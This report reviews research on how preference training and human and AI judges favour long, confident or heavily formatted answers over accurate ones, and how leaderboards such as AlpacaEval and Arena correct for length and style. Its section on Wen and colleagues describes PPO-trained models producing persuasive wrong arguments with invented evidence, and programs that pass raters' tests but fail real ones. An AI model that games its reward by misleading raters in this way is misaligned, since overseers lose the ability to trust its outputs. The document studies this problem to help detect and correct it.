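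This explanation fits an experiment in *FLAME*. Lin and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents, which were more accurate than the model's own. When the trained model wrote without the documents, false claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography, and correct ones fell from 13.5 to 12.7. It had apparently learned to write in similar detail without learning the facts. A reward model that favours detailed answers could have the same effect, especially on obscure subjects. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the model trained with ordinary DPO wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the SFT model wrote a shorter one. For Ji Sung, a well-known Korean actor, all the models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies.

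A reward can encourage detail and accuracy together. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first rewarded precision alone, and the model learned to write much shorter answers, because it is easier to state one correct fact than fifty without a mistake. They then used the reward

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

where *F* is the number of correct claims and *T* the total number of claims. The first term rewards precision. The second rewards correct detail, though each further claim adds less. The third is a bonus of μ if an AI judge prefers the new answer to one from the original model. That bonus addresses a loophole from an early experiment, in which the model answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and a long list of true statements about immigration law.

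With this reward, SFT and GRPO together lowered the rate of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of correct claims by 23 percent. The evaluation used a version of the same checker that supplied the reward, so some of the gain may reflect quirks of the checker. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward, which was 1 if the answer didn't contradict retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. This cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39 percent, with almost no loss of correct ones.

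### Wordy answers, doubt and difficulty

Question difficulty complicates any comparison between long and short answers. Wrong answers were longer than correct ones in all four models that Fatemi and colleagues compared, but hard questions may explain both the length and the errors.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, studied a similar pattern in very short answers. They gave 14 models questions with reference answers of one to three tokens, asked for replies that were as concise as possible, and counted any reply of more than three tokens as wordy. Some wordy replies repeated the question or added detail, while others were vague or listed several guesses. For example, one model was asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear and answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the correct answer was bunny costumes. GPT-4o's replies were wordy 29 percent of the time on average and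 50 percent of the time on questions about books and film scripts.

Each reply's score was the share of the reference answer's words that it contained. Wordy replies scored 12 points lower on average, even though this measure should favour longer replies, which have more chances to include the right word. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash on the book and film questions, where wordy replies scored 9 points higher.

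Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure. In the four models they examined, statistical measures of uncertainty rose with reply length. This fits the idea that uncertainty leads to both extra words and mistakes. If so, deleting the extra words would not make the answer right. Wordiness may be more useful as a warning sign, and the researchers used it that way, passing a question to a stronger model whenever the first model's reply was wordy. They didn't compare a short and a long reply by the same model to the same question, and a reply of four or five words is much shorter than the multi-paragraph answers that PPO produces.

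In *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) used questions that anyone could answer, to reduce the effect of difficulty. They took word problems from GSM8K, removed the final question and asked for a number already given in the text. In one item, John has been writing for 20 years, and the question is how many years he has been writing. Llama 2 Chat calculated how many books he had written and how much he had earned, then answered 10. The resulting dataset, GSM8K-Zero, has 2,978 questions, and the researchers estimate that 85 percent of them are valid.

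| Model | Answers with calculation | Accuracy without calculation | Accuracy with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47.1% | 96.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude 2 | 74.7% | 98.8% | 84.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 80.3% | 87.7% | 46.3% |
| PaLM | 29.2% | 40.9% | 40.6% |

Google's PaLM was an exception. Its accuracy was about the same with or without the needless calculation, and it often gave its answer before calculating, so the calculation could not change the answer. This suggests that needless calculation caused some of the other models' errors, though flawed questions may also have prompted more calculation.

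A second test supports this for some of the models. Chiang and Lee told the models that they could skip the reasoning if a question was simple enough. The share of Llama 2 Chat 70B's answers that contained calculations then fell from 80 to 54 percent, and its overall accuracy rose from 54.5 to 73.3 percent. Claude 2 also calculated much less often, but its accuracy stayed at about 88 percent, so most of its unnecessary calculations had evidently been harmless.

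Chiang and Lee tested whether a reward model might encourage this habit by having ChatGPT and GPT-4 choose between long answers and a bare statement of the correct number. When both answers were correct, both judges preferred the long one. When the long answer was wrong, ChatGPT still consistently chose it, while GPT-4 chose it 34 percent of the time and the short correct answer 61 percent of the time. Borisov and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as showing that GPT-4 systematically prefers long answers even when they are wrong. Still, a judge with that error rate on a trivial question would be a poor source of training data.

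### Extra text on easy questions

YapBench also leaves out hard questions, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the extra text it measures. Its prompts are 126 simple factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 inputs that are too unclear to act on, such as a row of punctuation marks. For each model, Borisov and colleagues took the median amount of extra text for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians.

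Of the 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest average excess, at 22.7 characters. Kimi K2 was next at 44.7, followed by GPT-4 at 51.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a 2023 model trained with RLHF, so that kind of training doesn't always make a model wordy on simple requests. Excess length can also vary widely within one model, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.2 wrote a median of 21 unnecessary characters around a line of code and 190 in response to unclear input.

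Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in wordiness, and with so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in nine. The published ranking ends with models from late 2025, but Borisov and colleagues add later ones to an online leaderboard.

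The researchers did not score correctness because they thought nearly any chat model could answer these prompts. That is reasonable for the answers themselves but not for the text around them. In their example about the largest planet, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added facts about its size and other features. The researchers describe these additions as correct, but DeepSeek's answer includes the claim that the Great Red Spot has raged for at least 400 years. The earliest possible sightings of the storm date from the 1660s, less than 400 years ago.

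### Where length helps

Writing out the steps of a problem can help a model solve it. Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely than those trained with DPO to work through math problems step by step without being shown an example. They suggest that this may explain PPO's advantage in reasoning. On GSM8K, PPO raised accuracy from 46 to 53 percent, or to 58 percent with a larger reward model. The result did not fully carry over to a newer model based on Llama 3. PPO lowered that model's reasoning score from 58.6 to 57.0 with a small reward model, but raised it to 60.8 with a large one.

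Nohara and colleagues trained versions of three models to reason at different lengths and tested them all on mathematics and one on code as well. In many cases, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. A length penalty can therefore help or hurt accuracy, depending on how long the model's reasoning is to begin with. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a length penalty averaged about 6,600 tokens and solved 24.7 percent. The version trained without a penalty used more than 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5 percent.

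Nohara and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. That answer was correct more often as solutions got longer, even where the accuracy of individual solutions had stopped improving, because the wrong answers were more scattered. Long reasoning can therefore help when a system samples many solutions and takes a vote, but a user who sees only one solution doesn't get that benefit.

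## Do human raters and AI judges notice errors in polished answers?

Crowd workers miss many errors, even blatant ones. AI judges from 2023 and 2024 caught more of them but often gave them less weight than detail or style. Experts did better than crowd workers but also let small errors pass. PPO with a reward built on such judgments does little to discourage the errors that judges overlook or give little weight.

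### Wrong answers that persuade raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) ran PPO and then measured how often answers were correct and how often people approved them.

The study used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

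For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Arena and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such questions. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so during PPO the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

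The raters were more skilled than typical crowd workers. For the reading task, they were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

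The table shows how PPO changed the raters' judgments. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as right, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
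| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing randomly between two options.

Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after PPO. They also spent slightly longer on the PPO model's programs. Wen and colleagues found that the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory before PPO. After PPO, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read but could still pass every test a rater wrote. In one example, the PPO model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 27 percent of the benchmark's, compared with 58 percent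 for the SFT model's program.

As a check, the team also ran PPO with true correctness as the reward. The model's correctness improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the problem was the rewards, not PPO itself.

### A dispute over the training set-up

Other researchers, who had planned to build on this experiment, found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the code gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each story. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and estimated that 86 to 89 percent of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story. PPO could therefore hardly teach the model to choose the right answer, but it could teach the model to argue convincingly. When the researchers ran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer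 letter for about 98 percent of questions.

The programming task had milder flaws. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable solutions.

The critics then reran the training for one of the three cases, the reading task with the Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer version of Llama that could handle longer texts, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment.

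The critics also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, unlike when they ran the original code. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the shortened stories alone were not enough to reproduce the original decline. The critics didn't determine whether the new model or the new prompts prevented that decline.

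The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, meant to imitate supervision by people who don't have time to check a long article. They also said that many developers cut off long texts in training, and that they had never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive people. The critics pointed out that the paper doesn't mention these design choices.

The critique weakens the claim that standard PPO training produces misleading answers, at least for the reading task. It doesn't undermine the finding that raters approved more wrong answers after PPO, even with the full passage available. The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of the programming result.

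The faulty set-up isn't wholly unrealistic, since reward models for open questions often have no source text either.

### Planted errors

PPO changed the arguments and programs in many ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much each kind of flaw matters to a judge. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) controlled the flaws by having GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with several minor errors, with several major errors, with spelling mistakes, and with bad grammar. GPT-4 wrote each version at about 100 words and again at about 50, and the researchers corrected by hand any answers that didn't follow the instructions.

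The major errors were not subtle. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, GPT-4 and Claude 1. They compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. The table gives some of the ratings:

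| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors above answers that are short or have bad grammar. The crowd workers did, rating long answers with major errors above short correct ones. The AI judges only partly fit this conclusion. They preferred answers with several minor errors to short ones, and answers with major errors to those with bad grammar, but they preferred a short correct answer to one with major errors. The experts did not fit it, since they ranked answers with major errors last of the five types of answer and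 rated those with several minor errors about the same as short ones.

The crowd workers' ratings are close together, which suggests that they often didn't notice the errors. By these ratings, a correct answer would beat an equally long one with major errors only 59 percent of the time when crowd workers judge, 83 percent when experts do, and 97 percent when GPT-4 does. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had written the answers.

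GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for length. Its ratings imply that it would prefer a correct 100-word answer to a correct 50-word answer 90 percent of the time. The instructions listed level of detail as a criterion, so some preference for longer answers was reasonable. But GPT-4 sometimes chose a longer answer with major errors over a short correct one, even when its explanation mentioned the errors.

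As a remedy, Wu and Aji asked judges to compare answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated a rating for each. This helped GPT-4 considerably. Its accuracy ratings were 1158 for short correct answers and 993 for longer answers with several minor errors, reversing its overall preference. It also rated answers with bad grammar as more accurate than answers with major errors.

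Scoring accuracy separately failed with the crowd workers. Even when asked only about accuracy, they rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955. Separate scores can stop a judge from letting detail make up for errors, but only if the judge notices the errors. PPO also needs a single reward, so developers who combine the scores still have to decide how much an error should lower it.

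### How AI judges weigh errors against style

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured this trade-off on Arena-Hard. They took all the answers of one model that scored well, altered them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The model's score changed as follows:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
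| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Compressing the answers lowered their scores almost five times as much as putting a factual error in each one. The researchers had told the rewriting model to keep every factual claim, so the compressed answers should have contained the same information. The researchers added the errors by hand, for instance by changing a claim that a condition always holds to say that it never does. However, extreme compression can make a text hard to read, and one wrong fact may be a small part of a long technical answer.

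In another test, the researchers asked four AI judges to rate answers for style, completeness, correctness, safety, conciseness and overall quality. Across the models they tested, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The style figure may exaggerate the influence of style, because a judge that gives an answer a high overall score may also raise its style score. The correlation with correctness is also high, but it is based on the judges' own ratings of correctness, not on whether the answers were actually correct.

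To measure substance without a judge, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench (for "Substance Outweighs Style") from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers. It has 152,380 test items and gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to test three versions of Llama 3, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, before and after DPO:

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | AI judge's score |
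|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the other two, while world knowledge fell slightly in all three. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, and safety improved by more than a point only with the Magpie data. These results came from DPO, but Ivison and colleagues got similar results with PPO.

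The paper compares the rankings of eight leading models on Arena-Hard with their rankings on HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.51, so the abstract goes too far in claiming that AI judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of this kind. Arena-Hard's correlation with people's votes on Arena was higher, at 0.81. These figures suggest that AI judges track human preferences better than they track correct answers, but eight models are too few to measure the difference reliably.

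### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting can affect a judge's choice even when an answer's claims stay the same. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in existing datasets. In about 50,000 human votes from Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. The preferred answers were also more likely to have bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 generally favoured these features more strongly, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

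Better answers may have more formatting, so these differences don't prove that anyone chose an answer for its formatting. For a stricter test, the researchers took 200 answers with each feature, removed the feature, and had several AI judges and reward models compare the two versions. The table shows how often four of them preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half. An unbiased model would score 50 percent.

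| Model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |

All four strongly favoured bold text, but they disagreed about emojis and exclamation marks. A language model's style could therefore depend on which one it was trained against. High percentages in this test mean that a feature reliably breaks ties between otherwise identical answers. They don't show how serious an error the feature could outweigh, although the researchers describe individual cases where GPT-4 preferred worse content with better formatting. People did not take this test, so the evidence about their formatting preferences is weaker.

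A reward model can pick up such a bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text from a preference dataset, then added pairs that differed only in that the preferred answer had bold text. When these made up 0.7 percent of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5 to 88 percent. The same proportion of pairs with lists raised its preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 percent. So few examples may have been enough because nothing else in the data contradicted them.

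The researchers then trained a language model with a reward model that favoured bold text and lists. PPO increased this formatting more than ordinary DPO did, and so did a version of DPO that repeatedly generates and scores new answers. Methods that keep generating new answers have more chances to find and reinforce whatever the reward model favours.

Removing every pair with bold text or lists from the training data discarded 57 percent of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. The researchers had more success with a version of ODIN that separates formatting, instead of length, from quality. It reduced the preference for bold text from 89 to 54.5 percent with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark.

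### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

A reader who can't check an answer may take a detailed explanation as a sign that the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying explanation length. The researchers showed 179 people answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Depending on the model, long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

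People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But the explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a random correct answer above a random wrong one was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with only the nine-word statement, a difference too small to be reliable. Guessing would give 50 percent.

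This is better evidence about length than most preference studies provide, because the researchers changed the explanation but not the answer. Most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves, as a rater working outside their own field would. If raters prefer answers they believe are correct, longer explanations could win more comparisons without being more accurate.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60 percent at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78 percent on the same measure. People judged the answers more accurately when Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched those probabilities, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low.

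Spending more time may not make raters much more accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with help that included retrieved text and AI explanations. The time they took barely correlated with their accuracy, though some may have spent longer because they found the claims harder. When people were wrong, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

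### Do references and search help?

Tone can also make false information more credible. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people asked a health chatbot a question and received a false answer. They trusted the answer more when the chatbot was more conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) gives the example of a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The experiment varied how conversational the chatbot was, not the length of its answers, so it doesn't show that people trust longer answers more.

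The researchers also tested ways to encourage checking. A small warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer. Nearly half of those who had the option clicked it. Some of them may have been more sceptical from the start, although in one version of the experiment everyone had to click the button to continue.

Even people who can search the web don't always check a chatbot's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and this depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer itself. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot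 had a warm manner. Those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not.

The evidence on AI judges is less direct. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of automatic fact-checkers suggests that search helps, since the checker that used Google agreed with people more often than the one limited to a Wikipedia page. But these tools check one claim at a time. A judge that compares whole answers must also weigh how much an error matters, and GPT-4 sometimes discounted errors it had already found.

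Wu and Aji tested judges that had no search or reference answers, as did Feuer and colleagues, so their results don't show how well a 2026 judge with either would do. Search would probably help a judge find factual errors, but other guidance can mislead it, as the rubrics seem to have done in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

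## Can preference scores be corrected for length and style?

If judges favour longer and more heavily formatted answers by a measurable amount, researchers can try to subtract that amount from the scores. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression to human comparisons of summaries to estimate how they would have come out at equal length. Since 2024, two well-known chatbot rankings, AlpacaEval and Arena, have applied the same idea to whole leaderboards. The correction works fairly well against models that win by writing more, but less well when the extra text is part of what makes an answer good. It also can't show whether an answer is true.

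### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, which in 2024 was also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that it prefers the new answer, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what this win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice between a model *m* and the baseline *b* on an instruction *x* from three terms:

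$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

As before, σ turns the total into a probability. The model term is the difference in general quality. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. Here γ<sub>x</sub> is the instruction's difficulty, and the ψ values set how much that difficulty affects each model.

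In the length term, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function flattens out as the difference grows. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 76 percent of the maximum effect, and one two standard deviations longer gets 96 percent. Each model has its own coefficient φ<sub>m</sub>, which depends on whether the model does better on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline than on those where it wrote less.

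To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions over all the instructions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50 percent against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30 into 70.

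As a test, the researchers asked several models to answer as concisely as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or with as much detail as possible. A good measure of a model shouldn't change much with one sentence in the prompt. The table gives the win rates in percent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
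|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

On the raw measure, writing more was enough to move Claude 2.1 from a tie with the older GPT-4 to a lead of almost nine points. With length control, writing more only brought it level with the older GPT-4. Across the models tested, the typical variation between the three prompts fell from about 25 percent of the win rate to 10 percent. Even with length control, asking for brevity lowered the older GPT-4's score by almost nine points. Part of that drop may reflect worse answers, because a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

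The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. The older GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, while an open model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight. In general, closed models gained and open models trained on preferences lost the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's bias towards length.

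Dubois and colleagues' main evidence for the new ranking is that it agrees more closely with Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is probably real, though a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard. Arena's ranking at the time had no correction for length, so it still reflected its voters' own preference for long answers. The better match therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more than the voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected scores measure accuracy better, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena's voters may focus on surface features instead of facts.

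This kind of regression can also be gamed by shortening bad answers. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, which is appropriate for a model that mostly writes fragments. But because the bad answers were now all short, the regression attributed the losses to length, and the controlled win rate was 25.9 percent. A penalty on large values of φ<sub>m</sub> reduced this to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

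Simpler corrections did worse overall. One averages the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter ones, much as non-length reward gain (NRG) averages over buckets of similar length. Its correlation with Arena was 0.95, and the truncation trick raised its score by 40.8 points. Another, which divides the win rate by a function of the length difference, had a correlation of 0.96 and was less affected by truncation than the regression was. AdapAlpaca, from Hu and colleagues, avoids regression by choosing a reference answer of similar length.

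### Style control on Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post from August 2024 by the research group that then ran Arena, extended the idea to human votes and to formatting. It opens with two questions that users had been asking: why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked so low. Arena already estimated each model's strength β with a Bradley–Terry regression on the votes. LMSYS added a term for each of four style features:

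$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalized } \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}$$

The features *f<sub>k</sub>* are the numbers of tokens, headings, lists and bold passages in each answer. Dividing each difference by the sum of the two counts makes it proportional, which reflects that 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Before normalization, the fraction is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens and 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

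Unlike AlpacaEval's φ<sub>m</sub>, each γ<sub>k</sub> is the same for all models. The regression estimates it together with the models' strengths, so a strong model that writes long answers does not automatically make length look valuable. The length coefficient depends mostly on how results between the same two models change when the lengths of their answers vary.

An invented example shows how such a correction works. Suppose a PPO model wins 58 percent of comparisons with the SFT model, its answers have 230 tokens and the SFT model's have 100, and the length coefficient is 0.5, applied to the fraction without normalization. The calculation has three steps:

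1. A win rate of 58 percent corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.323.
2. The length term is 0.5 × (230 − 100)/(230 + 100) = 0.197.
3. Subtracting it leaves 0.126, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53 percent.

Length would then account for five of the eight points by which the PPO model's win rate exceeded 50 percent. But this estimate depends heavily on the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.25, the adjusted win rate would be 56 percent, and with 0.82 the model would have no lead. A real analysis would estimate the coefficient from the data and use the answer lengths in each pair instead of two average lengths.

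On Arena's votes, LMSYS estimated these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has a much larger effect than formatting. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual for normalized features, an answer that is one unit longer has a 56 percent chance of beating one from an equally strong model. The same increase in lists gives a 51 percent chance. Formatting looks much more important when the regression omits length, presumably because answers with lists and headings also tend to be longer.

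Bold text seems to influence these voters far less than it influenced GPT-4 Turbo in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but those tests compared answers that were otherwise almost identical.

Several models changed places. The table shows overall ranks, with many ties:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
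| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

These results largely answer the two opening questions. Style had raised GPT-4o mini's ranking and lowered the Claude models' rankings. The changes were similar on hard prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS overstates the change for Llama 3.1 405B when it writes that the model rose substantially. It stayed sixth overall and moved from fourth to third on hard prompts.

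Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than for length, although voters responded far more to length. This is possible because a model's change in rank depends both on how much voters care about a feature and on how much the model's use of it differs from that of other models.

### Tone, and the dispute over Llama 4

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji count and tone to Arena's regression. A Gemini model sorted each chatbot's replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

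These win rates also reflect other differences between the models that use each tone. In the regression, the coefficients for tone were −0.043 for negative, −0.026 for neutral, 0.015 for positive and 0.029 for very positive, all much smaller in size than the 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so voters apparently didn't favor them apart from the cheerful tone that often accompanies them. Even so, the extra controls noticeably lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7, whose tone is more neutral.

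That experimental version had reached second place on Arena, but the downloadable model was different, and users began to ask about the discrepancy. Arena responded on 8 April in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said it would add the downloadable version to the ranking. It also said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Arena was changing its own policies as a result. Willison also quoted a later remark by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

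The episode is strong evidence that a developer can raise a preference score by tuning for it, though the two versions may have differed in more than style. It also points to a problem that no style regression can fix, which is that developers can choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing on Arena that allowed this. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 8 points too high through luck alone.

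Arena still lets companies test unreleased models under code names. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has marked these models' scores as preliminary until they receive enough new votes after public release.

### What the leaderboards do now

Style control now appears to be the default for Arena's text ranking. Arena's *FAQ* describes it as part of the rating system. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard back to an ordinary Bradley–Terry regression because style had different effects on search answers, which implies that the correction was standard elsewhere. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

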